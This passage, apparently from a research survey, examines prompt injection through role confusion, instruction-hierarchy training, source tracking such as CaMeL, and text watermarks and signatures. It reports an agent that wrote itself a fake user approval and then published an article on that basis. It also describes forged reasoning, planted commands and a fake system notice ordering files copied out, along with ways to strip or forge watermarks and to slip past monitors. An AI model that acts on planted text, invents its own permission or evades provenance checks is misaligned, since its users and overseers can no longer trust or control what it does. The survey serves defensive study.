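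When another model rewrote the forged passages in ordinary prose while keeping their argument, average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. (The paper also gives these two figures for gpt-oss-20b alone, although elsewhere it puts that model's success rate above 80 per cent.) In gpt-oss-20b, the average probability of reasoning for the forged text fell from 79 to 29 per cent. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68 per cent, so the original forgeries scored higher on this measure than the genuine reasoning did.

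The second experiment used an agent that had to summarise a web page containing a planted command. The command was the same in all 1,000 trials, but the researchers varied the text around it, including what that text claimed about the source. They measured how strongly the command itself registered as user text and grouped the trials by this measure. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of trials in the lowest group and 70 per cent in the highest.

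Some kinds of surrounding text might make better attacks, so the researchers also fitted a regression that controlled for the claimed source. The coefficient for the probe's reading was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the reading multiplied the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. That would raise a success rate of 20 per cent to about 31 per cent. At the same reading, attacks that claimed to come from the user had about 2.3 times the odds of success of those that claimed to come from the assistant, so the probe does not capture everything that made an attack work.

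### Reconciling the effects of label and style

Li and colleagues found that many models mark messages by label alone, which seems to contradict this. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and both models recognised assistant messages as their own, so they can use a label.

The studies' designs explain most of the difference. Li and colleagues held style fixed, so even a small effect of the label would show. Ye and colleagues made style and label conflict to see which had more influence. Their probes also depend on the label having an effect, because a classifier could not distinguish identical texts under five labels unless the labels changed the model's states.

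A simplified probe with two roles shows how both results can hold. Suppose a reasoning label adds 2 to the score for reasoning, a user label subtracts 2, and a reasoning style adds 5. On neutral web text, the score is 2 or −2, which gives the reasoning role a probability of 88 or 12 per cent, so the probe detects labels well. On text in a reasoning style, the score is 7 with the reasoning label and 3 with the user label, or 99.9 and 95 per cent. The label shifts the score by 4 points in both cases, but it hardly changes the percentage on the styled text. Ye and colleagues describe labels as "weak offsets" to style.

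The mark separates the assistant label from the user and system labels, but many attacks on agents cross the boundary between two outside sources, the tool and the user. Li and colleagues did not test the tool label. If models separate tool from user as weakly as they separate user from system, the labels would do little to stop tool text in a user's style from passing as the user's. The assistant role doesn't look much safer, because text in the assistant's style still had an assistant probability of 85 to 98 per cent when Ye and colleagues put it under a tool label.

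The two studies together support only the conclusion that many models register the label but can be swayed by style. Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, drew a stronger conclusion, taking the role-confusion paper to confirm that models cannot distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. Neither study gave a model text whose style conflicted with its label and then asked the model who wrote it.

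### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can find information in a model's states that does not affect its behaviour. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated parts of the study on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests. The main results were in the same direction as the original ones.

Mogford then pushed the model's states along the probe's direction for reasoning, without changing the text. This changed the probe's reading but hardly affected behaviour. When the reading was pushed to about 93 per cent for both kinds of attack, those in the original style succeeded 75 per cent of the time and rewritten ones 25 per cent. But pushing the states along a direction designed to change compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak to show anything. Replacing the states of the styled passages with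 those of the rewritten ones reduced success from 75 to 25 per cent, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much, so the drop could not be attributed to the perceived role.

Two other observations are evidence against the probe's reading being the cause, although Mogford does not consider them decisive. About 95 per cent of the difference between the states for styled and rewritten passages lay outside the directions that the probe uses. Among attacks in the same style, the reading no longer predicted which would succeed. This weakens the paper's result that success rose from 9 to 90 per cent across 626 attempts with forged reasoning, because half of those attempts used the original style and half used the rewritten one.

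Ye replied to Mogford that the probe measures a consequence of role perception and doesn't identify the internal feature that drives it. On this view, the experiment with the fixed command is better causal evidence. Ye argued that any other factor behind both the probe's reading and the command's success would have to vary with real labels, respond to false claims about the source, and influence compliance, and would therefore be the perceived role or part of it.

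The argument also requires the surrounding text to affect compliance only through the perceived role. That text might instead make the command more noticeable, or make it look more like something to carry out. The claimed source has a separate effect in the regression, which could reflect one of these other routes or an imprecise probe.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied the related question of whether a command in a prompt is there for the model to carry out or only to summarise. Quotation marks could give away the command's role, so the researchers trained a probe on one pairing of quotation marks and role and tested it on the reverse pairing. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.92 on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.51 for a classifier that used only length, punctuation and similar features.

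They then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and swapped the part of the model's state along the role direction. The swap never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it did in 82 to 98 per cent of cases at layers 18 to 22. Both prompts in each pair were genuine instructions, so this direction seems to carry information about the tool as well as the role.

Edits along the role direction also did little against real attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions, they left attack success near its starting rate of 34.6 per cent for tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Yu and colleagues calculated another direction from the difference between agents that had obeyed attacks and agents that had resisted them, and edits along that one cut success to 21.2 per cent. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar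 gap between what a probe can detect and what edits can change. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could tell from early layers whether a prompt contained an attack, but edits before layer 19 had almost no effect on compliance.

Role confusion therefore remains a plausible cause of prompt injection, and there is good evidence that it predicts whether injections succeed in at least one agent. The evidence that style affects their success is stronger than the evidence that it does so by changing the variable the probe measures.

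### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 extend the picture to more recent models. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probe to measure how closely outside text resembles system text inside Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless prompts and separated the attacks that worked from those that failed:

| Detector and model | AUROC for successful attacks | AUROC for failed attacks |
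|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Role probe, Gemma | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection, Qwen | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection, Gemma | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe was better at detecting attacks that worked, as the theory of role confusion predicts. The general injection probe was better at detecting attacks that failed, perhaps because the model can more easily resist attacks that it easily recognizes.

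The choice of attacks may have favored the role probe. Gupta and Tembey rewrote some failed attacks to sound more authoritative and kept the ones that then succeeded. These strengthened attacks made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma and 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The gap between successful and failed attacks was larger on Qwen, so this selection is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap on that model.

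Plain labels describing a text's purpose also strongly affect recent commercial models. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) gave models a question and a statement they could reuse as the answer. GPT-5.5 adopted the statement 95.6 per cent of the time when it was labelled an instruction, 72.4 per cent when it had no label, and 11.4 per cent when it was labelled an example. The effect was much weaker on maths problems that the model had to work out. Following such labels is sensible when the user wrote them, but the danger is that an outsider can write them too.

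### False messages without an attacker

A model can also produce the misleading text itself. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (April 2026), the software developer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Claude Code to list the worst errors in a draft article. According to Dwyer, Claude found five typos, wrote a message saying that they were intentional and that it should publish the article, and then published it. When Dwyer questioned this, Claude replied that the message had come from the user. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argues that this is a different problem from hallucination or missing permission controls.

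Young reported similar cases with Claude 4.6 and 4.7. In one, Claude asked whether it should save its changes, and an approval appeared that the user had not typed. Claude had started to act on the approval when the user stopped it. Once told the user had not typed it, Claude said the message had seemed to come from the user and that it would disregard it. Young worries that a model could come to excuse cheating by inventing a user who permits it.

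These reports fit role confusion, since the approvals sounded like a user and Claude treated them as coming from one. But readers can't tell from the display alone whether the software mislabeled the message. Investigators could distinguish the two explanations with a log of the tokens the model produced and the labels the software added.

### What this means for monitors

These tests used agents and chat models, and none measured a monitor's ratings. A monitor judges the text instead of acting on it, and it often has no tools that a planted command could misuse, so an attack that works on an agent may fail on its monitor.

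A monitor is more exposed in other ways. The role labels in a quoted transcript are ordinary text and lack even the modest influence of real ones. A monitor could also mistake a planted sentence for the user's permission, which would be a serious error even if the monitor obeyed no planted instructions. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it may misread the sentence in the same way the agent did.

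The results from Gupta and Tembey suggest another problem with testing monitors by counting how many injections they flag. A monitor could score well by catching the obvious attacks, which the agent would mostly have resisted, while missing the ones that change what the agent does.

One condition in the gardening test does resemble monitoring. The probe gave 85 per cent when the model's own reasoning appeared under a user label, which is also how a copy of the agent's model sees the agent's reasoning when reviewing it in a fresh conversation. A copy of gpt-oss-20b might therefore process the agent's reasoning much as it processes its own. It would not necessarily be lenient, since Khullar and colleagues found that monitors in fresh conversations hardly favoured their own patches. But those monitors were rating code, and the result may not hold for a monitor that also reads the reasoning behind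 it.

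## Rules and message formats that rank sources

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Under both sets of rules, instructions in a tool result have no authority of their own, however official they sound. The two sets differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement.

### Two published rankings

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. The highest level, root, consists of rules in the document that no message can override. System messages, which only OpenAI can add, rank next, followed by developer messages, user messages, and guidelines, which are defaults that context alone is enough to override. The last category, "No Authority", covers tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text inside any other message.

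OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the spec's reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the chain of command "remains fundamentally unchanged". The spec now lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks.

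The levels depend on role labels, but under OpenAI's definitions a label doesn't always identify the source. The user role is for end users, but it is also a "catch-all" for any data a developer wants the model to have. The assistant role can contain prefills as well as the model's own output.

Users and developers can explicitly give authority to a tool result, for example by asking the model to follow the instructions on a company wiki. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a model may in some cases also treat relevant tool outputs as having "implicit authority" if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A coding agent can then follow a project's style guide without being told to. But the model must now infer what the user would want, and an outsider can exploit this, as with the planted maintainers' comments in Khullar and colleagues'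 tests.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Most of it explains considerations for Claude to weigh, in the hope that Claude could work out any rules itself. It names three principals, the parties whose instructions Claude gives weight to. Anthropic has "the highest level of authority", according to *Understanding Principals*, an online copy of the relevant chapter. Operators, who build products on Claude, get roughly the trust an employee gives a manager, and users get the trust due to an adult member of the public. The ranking isn't strict, because operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against users' basic interests.

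Tool results, documents and search results are not principals. Claude should treat any instructions in them as information and decide what to do based on what its principals want. Anthropic's rank makes it an obvious target for impersonation. Claude should therefore assume by default that Anthropic is not in the conversation and be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for it.

### A tool result that claims to be a system notice

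Suppose the agent with the full disk lists the contents of the backup folder. The last line of the result looks like a system notice that the disk is failing, with an order for the agent to copy everything to an outside server.

Under the Model Spec, the notice has no authority of its own because it arrived in a tool message, even though its text contains the word "system". The agent then has to check whether anyone has delegated authority to the notice. The user asked for more free space, which hardly implies permission to send company files elsewhere. OpenAI also tells models to ask for confirmation before a high-stakes action when the provenance of an instruction is unclear. The agent should therefore leave the files where they are and tell the user about the notice.

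Claude should reach the same result for a slightly different reason. The folder listing is not a principal, so the instruction in it is only information about what the listing contains. If the notice claimed to come from Anthropic, Claude would have reason to be more suspicious. Claude can be less wary of an unverified message that asks for more caution, such as one telling it to stop deleting files, because it would usually agree to that even if the request came from the user.

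The notice may still be true. Software sometimes adds its own text to messages, as UK AISI's testing framework did by accident, and disks fail. The agent can believe the notice if it is credible, even if the notice has no authority to direct it. The agent could lose the backups if it ignored the warning completely, or leak them if it obeyed. Checking the disk with another tool would show whether it is failing without requiring the agent to follow the notice's instructions.

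*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) formalises this distinction by splitting a message *m* in a context *C* into an instruction component ψ_I(*m*, *C*), which is the behaviour the message calls for, and a data component ψ_D(*m*, *C*), which is content to process without acting on it. Both components depend on context. In the paper's example, the same email contains no instruction in one conversation but implies an order to share confidential details in another. So a program cannot simply sort messages into instructions and data before the model reads them.

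Information can also control an action without being an instruction. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which an agent pays a user's invoices automatically but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed. The invoice has no authority in either case. The user has authorised the payments, but the account number determines where the money goes, so the agent has to judge whether to trust it.

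The new text applies a similar idea to memory. A model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model can follow this provenance rule only if its stored notes record whether the user stated each item or the model inferred it.

### Training models to follow the ranking

Wallace and colleagues (2024) introduced the instruction hierarchy, a policy that ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, and trained a model to follow it. OpenAI later added the developer level.

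Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's more recent training method. They define the policy as a narrowing set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the role at rank *i*, counting from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the set of acceptable responses shrinks to French answers without the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both messages, so the formula discards the user's request. The formula is too blunt when one message asks for both the PIN and an answer in French, because it discards the whole message, including the harmless request for French. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) states the aim better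 by saying that the model should reject the conflicting parts and still help with the rest.

Each training task in *IH-Challenge* has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as including the word "kiwi", and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed it. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model being trained fail. It tests the message on the current version of that model and revises it based on the result. The model being trained then earns a reward if it follows the higher-ranking instruction. Because a program checks the response, the model can't earn the reward by persuading a judge.

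A model could still learn to refuse anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. Without these tasks, robustness rose from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-5-Mini. These are some of the results:

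| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of robustness | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between developer and user messages | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Wins against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

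The perfect score is on a fixed set of attacks. The training makes other successful attacks harder to find but does not eliminate them. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people, usually with a share of a $510 bounty per target, to attack the models and revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The researchers also trained a model to attack the finished version, and its success rate rose gradually as it learned.

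The researchers then added a monitor, which was the same trained model reading the conversation and its own response in a separate prompt. Human attackers now succeeded on 7.1 per cent of tasks, or about 19 successes instead of 31. The difference could partly be chance, but it suggests that a model can catch some of its own failures when it reviews them separately. The monitor may also reduce capability. In the tests on fixed attacks, adding safeguards of this kind to the trained model reduced its capability further and made it only slightly more robust, or sometimes less robust.

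Tests by other researchers have been less encouraging. In *IHEval* (2025), the best open model resolved only 48 per cent of conflicts between ranks correctly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences, some of them based on training. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Both studies predate *IH-Challenge*, so they don't show how well this model would do, but they are a reason to be cautious about a defence's first results.

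A high score also doesn't show that a model is using the role labels. A system message normally comes first and sounds like a rule, so a model could do well by favouring early text that sounds like a rule. The trained model did become more robust against attacks that insert a false system message, which suggests it learned more than this shortcut. A stricter test would swap the labels on two conflicting instructions and check whether the model's choice changes with them. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that models can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranking request, and style can override labels in a model's internal states.

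Four ranks may also be too few. A company's wiki and an anonymous web page both reach an agent as tool results, but few people would trust them equally. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, including separate ranks for the platform's rules and each user's settings, but still puts all data and tool outputs at the bottom. Five ranks produce ten pairs that can conflict. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five ranks from fixed role labels, and it is unclear whether they can generalise to many more.

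### Marking every token with its source

An ordinary role label appears only before the text. Tong Wu and colleagues (2024), whose work Guo and colleagues cite, proposed adding the source to every token instead. Their method, Instructional Segment Embedding, takes the list of numbers that represents each token and adds a second list that depends on where the token came from:

input = *e*(token) + *s*(source)

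Suppose the token "delete" is the vector (3, 1), and the software adds a mark of (0, 2) to tokens from the user and (0, −2) to tokens from outside data. The model then receives (3, 3) when the user writes "delete" and (3, −1) when a web page contains it. An outsider can choose the words but not the mark, because the software supplies it.

The method raised average accuracy under attack by up to 15.75 per cent on one benchmark and 18.68 per cent on another. It did not make the models worse at following ordinary instructions, and on one test they improved by up to 4.1 per cent. The main drawback is that a developer has to train the model with the added marks and change the software that supplies its input, which someone who pays to use a closed model cannot do.

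Marking every token with its source makes the source harder to lose, but the model still has to learn how to use the mark. The mark may influence the model more than an ordinary label does, but nothing in the design prevents later layers from giving more weight to style. If the software assigned the source correctly, the design guarantees that the correct source is in the model's input, but not that the model will act on it.

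### Tracking sources outside the model

Software around the model can enforce limits even if the model is fooled, most simply by checking permissions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before its always-on agents act. But a check on permissions alone would let an agent delete the old backups if the user has the right to delete them, even if the idea came from a planted file. To prevent that, the software also has to check what led to the call.

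*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tracks the sources of an agent's data. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a disk report to the person whose address is in a notes file. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to read the notes, find the address and send the report. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.

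If the notes also contain an order to delete the backups, the order has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting and the model that read the order cannot call tools. If someone has replaced the address in the notes, the second model may return the false one. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a rule can block the email or ask the user to approve it. The changed bank details posed the same problem, but here the software checks the source whether or not the model detects anything odd.

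On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, and someone has to write the rules about which data may go where. CaMeL is a poor fit for open-ended work, because an agent investigating a fault often can't plan its next step until it has read the last result.

The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its information. If the notes falsely state that the disk is healthy, the agent can repeat the error in the email without breaking any rule. The guarantee also depends on every input passing through the interpreter with the right source attached. An agent with unrestricted use of a command line could save a web page to a file and read it back later, and the record of the page's origin would be lost unless the software also tracked files.

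People can also make the record of sources inaccurate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article into a message without noticing that it ends with a request to search the user's email for private data and forward it. Software that tracks messages would record the whole text as the user's. OpenAI wants the model to notice that the last request doesn't fit the rest of the message and ask whether the user meant it.

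## Watermarks and signatures as proof of origin

Software that tracks sources, like CaMeL's interpreter, covers only text that stays inside one system. When a user pastes in an article or another company's agent sends a message, the text usually arrives without a record of where it came from. A watermark can remain in copied text because it is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A cryptographic signature is a separate piece of data that can accompany the text and ties the exact text to the holder of a secret key.

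### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known text watermark. It adjusts the scores from which software calculates a model's next-token probabilities:

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token (or the preceding few) to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which has a fixed share of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
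3. The software adds a bonus to the score of every green token and then draws the next token as usual.

The same preceding token always gives the same green list, but a different one gives a different list, so the watermark doesn't favour any word throughout a text. The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts how many tokens are green, and calculates:

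z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text contains about gT green tokens by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of that count. So z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds gT.

Suppose g is 0.25 and 45 per cent of the tokens in a marked text are green. A 200-token text then has 90 green tokens, compared with 50 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. A 20-token text has 9 green tokens, compared with 5 expected by chance, and z is only about 2.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. At 45 per cent green, a text needs about 75 tokens to reach that threshold, and a command to delete a folder has far fewer.

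A lower threshold would catch shorter texts, but by the usual approximation about 2 per cent of unmarked texts reach a z of 2.1. The approximation is poor for a text of 20 tokens, which reaches that score with 9 green tokens. The exact probability of 9 or more is 4.1 per cent. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that z-scores understate the rate of false alarms. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) avoids this problem by using an exact calculation, which still assumes that the green lists for different contexts are independent. The calculation also counts each pairing of a context and a token only once, so an agent that runs the same command fifty times provides hardly more evidence than one that runs it once.

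Predictable text is hard to watermark, however long it is. A bonus of 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², about 7.4. This raises a combined green probability of 25 per cent to 71 per cent. But if a single red token has a probability of 99 per cent, the bonus raises the green tokens only from 1 to 7 per cent, and the model still nearly always writes the red one. This is useful in code, where a different token could break the program.

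Suppose syntax and existing names fix 160 of the 200 tokens in a script. Those tokens are green a quarter of the time, as in unmarked text, and the other 40 are green 45 per cent of the time. The script then has 58 green tokens instead of the 50 expected in unmarked text, and z is 1.3. Code like this would need nearly 1,900 tokens to reach the threshold of 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that forbids red tokens. A detector can spot it after 16 tokens of any text, but an agent with that watermark couldn't write a file name that contained a red token.

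### How SynthID-Text differs

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It changes how the software samples from the model's probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves. The software draws several candidate tokens and gives each a random-looking score computed from the candidate, the key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and repeats this until one is left, which becomes the next token in the text.

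Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model that is equally likely to describe a cold day as "overcast" or "grey". In a single-round tournament, the model draws two candidate words and the one with the higher score wins. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0 in a given context, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey". That happens a quarter of the time, so the model writes "overcast" three times in four. In other contexts the scores are reversed, so each word still appears half the time over many contexts. The detector recalculates the scores and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

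If one word has a probability of 98 per cent, both candidates are that word 96 per cent of the time, and in those cases the tournament has no effect. SynthID-Text is therefore also weak on code, which is often predictable. It also skips repeated contexts to keep the model from making the same choice each time, so repetitive output carries less of the watermark.

Google's evaluation covered nearly twenty million live responses from its Gemini models, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

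### Deployment and legal duties

Most of the recent deployment is a response to European law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which United Nations University quotes, requires providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output so that software can detect it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and rules on making different companies' detectors work together take effect on 2 February 2027. About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary and qualifies its technical commitments with "as far as technically feasible".

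The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI output. CEPA, a policy institute, points out that California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. China goes further than the EU and also requires visible labels.

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it worldwide, and users cannot turn it off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including those that customers reach through other companies' clouds. In six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

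OpenAI has its own system, textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reported in October that OpenAI was introducing it for users in the EU and that developers anywhere could turn it on. textGrain combines ideas from green-list watermarks and from watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities, and it limits how much the watermark can reduce the output's randomness. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this design makes the watermark harder to detect.

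Only someone with the key, or with access to a detector that has it, can check for these marks. Anthropic has opened its detector to regulators, researchers, journalists and certain other organisations, and to some business customers that have their own legal duties. A company that sells monitoring software can't assume it will get access.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He had a model write out a number and then pick one of four words, and checked whether the number affected the choice as it would under a keyed watermark. Ten versions of this test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the model is watermarked.

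An experiment on a small open model showed how this could happen. If the watermarking software treats the prompt as text that has already occurred, it switches the watermark off wherever the model copies from the prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's version does this. In a system that does, a command an agent copies from a web page might carry no watermark, even though the agent's model generated every token.

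A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable 5.1's choices, of 0.57 on a probability scale, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and refused some numbers much more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, and one of them developed a shift of the same size without refusing anything, which suggests that the watermark was the cause. However, an unwatermarked Qwen model also showed a shift of about this size, so the size of the shift is weak evidence on its own.

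### Removing a mark

OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches 17 per cent after someone changes a quarter of the words.

A modest edit can weaken detection so much because the detector rebuilds each green list from the preceding token, so a token still counts as evidence only if neither it nor its predecessor has changed. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, 0.75², or 56 per cent, of positions still count. In the 200-token example, z falls from 6.5 to about 3.7. If the list depends on four preceding tokens, only 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of positions still count, and z falls below 2.

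Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent comparison of attacks in *MarkSec*. They tested six watermarks on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and set each detector to target a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A scrubbing attack succeeds if it makes a marked text undetectable. They also counted how often the attack removed the mark and left a text that received a grade of at least 3 from Prometheus, a language model built for grading.

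These results are averages over the three models after another language model simply rewrote the text. The texts were continuations of ordinary web pages. SIR is a green-list method whose list depends on the meaning of the preceding text, and UW adjusts the model's probabilities so that the changes cancel out on average.

| Watermark | Detected before rewriting | Mark removed, as a share of detected texts | Removed with acceptable quality, as a share of all texts |
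|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| SIR | 72% | 81% | 55% |
| UW | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| SynthID-Text | 97% | 89% | 82% |

SIR looks the most robust in the last column mostly because its detector missed more than a quarter of the texts before any rewriting. Among the texts it did detect, rewriting removed the mark about as often as with the plain green list. SynthID-Text was the easiest to detect in untouched text, but rewriting still made its mark undetectable most of the time.

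Attacks on watermarks rank very differently once the quality of the resulting text is considered. One attack uses the watermarked model's own token probabilities, which an outsider often can't get. Against SynthID-Text on two of the models, it removed 186 of 191 watermarks, but only 49 of the resulting texts were acceptable. Plain rewriting, which doesn't need those probabilities, removed 178 of 192 watermarks, and 170 of those texts were acceptable. A language model graded the texts and no people checked the scores independently, so it may overrate fluent machine prose.

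Li and colleagues also tested five attacks that first work out which tokens a green-list watermark favours. The best of these beat the best general attack by 13 and 3 percentage points in two of four settings, and fell short by 3 and 2 points in the other two. Rewriting already replaces most of the tokens, so knowing which ones the watermark favours adds little.

Detection can also fail without any attack. On Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, the SynthID-Text detector found the mark in only 113 of 200 untouched answers, compared with 192 of 200 for the web continuations. Failing to detect a mark is therefore weak evidence that a person, or a different model, wrote the text.

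### Forging a mark

A false mark could harm a monitoring system more than a missing one if someone treats marked text as trustworthy. Forgery is possible in principle because a watermark is detectable only if marked text differs statistically from unmarked text. The key makes this difference obvious, but someone without the key can still find it in a large enough sample. If a watermark favours certain words after "old", for example, it favours them every time "old" appears, so a forger can learn some of these preferences and imitate them without recovering the key.

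If a watermark's list of favored tokens depends on one preceding token rather than four, the watermark survives editing better, but its patterns also recur more often and are easier to learn.

In *MarkSec*, the detector accepted 98 to 100 per cent of the texts produced by one method of forging a green-list watermark, and 47 to 64 per cent of all the method's texts both passed the detector and met the quality standard. For a second method, the detector accepted 0 to 1 per cent of the texts, and none met both conditions. The first method assumes that the attacker can query the watermarked model and see its token probabilities, while the second uses only collected samples. The methods also differ in other ways, so access may not explain the whole gap.

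Later attacks may need less training data. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked passage and a watermarked paraphrase. The model had no access to the key, the detector or the workings of the watermark. On the PF watermark, 62 per cent of its rewritten texts were detected as watermarked and kept roughly the original meaning. An earlier method trained on 10,000 examples achieved a rate of 6 per cent.

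That comparison favours the new method, because the earlier one did worst on PF. The earlier method had succeeded 36 per cent of the time against the standard green list, even with a much smaller model. Still, the result shows that keeping the key and the detector secret doesn't prevent forgery. Neither study tried to forge SynthID-Text or textGrain, so it is still unknown how well the marks on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT resist forgery.

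It is hard to put a watermark, whether genuine or forged, in predictable text such as a short command. Huang and colleagues prove that when one next token is nearly certain, a writer who stays close to natural text can shift very little probability to other tokens.

An easier trick is to change a few words in text that has a genuine mark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes edits that reverse a text's meaning or insert hate speech while the mark survives. Suppose an agent writes a 200-token note that ends by saying nobody should delete the backups, and someone removes the "nobody". Even if the edit leaves the text with four fewer green tokens, z falls only from 6.5 to about 5.9.

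A watermark that survives paraphrasing will also tend to survive edits that change the text's meaning. An and colleagues try to avoid this by training a model to choose green lists that stay stable when the wording changes but not when the meaning does. They report that their method balances these two goals better than earlier ones but doesn't fully resolve the conflict between them.

### Signatures

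A cryptographic signature doesn't depend on word choice at all. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key and the message to calculate a signature:

signature = Sign(secret key, message)

Anyone can then run a check with the public key:

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

Signature verification fails if even one character of the message has changed, and without the secret key, no one can feasibly compute a valid signature for a new message. Signatures work as well for a five-token command as for a book. Unlike watermark detectors, they have a negligible false alarm rate.

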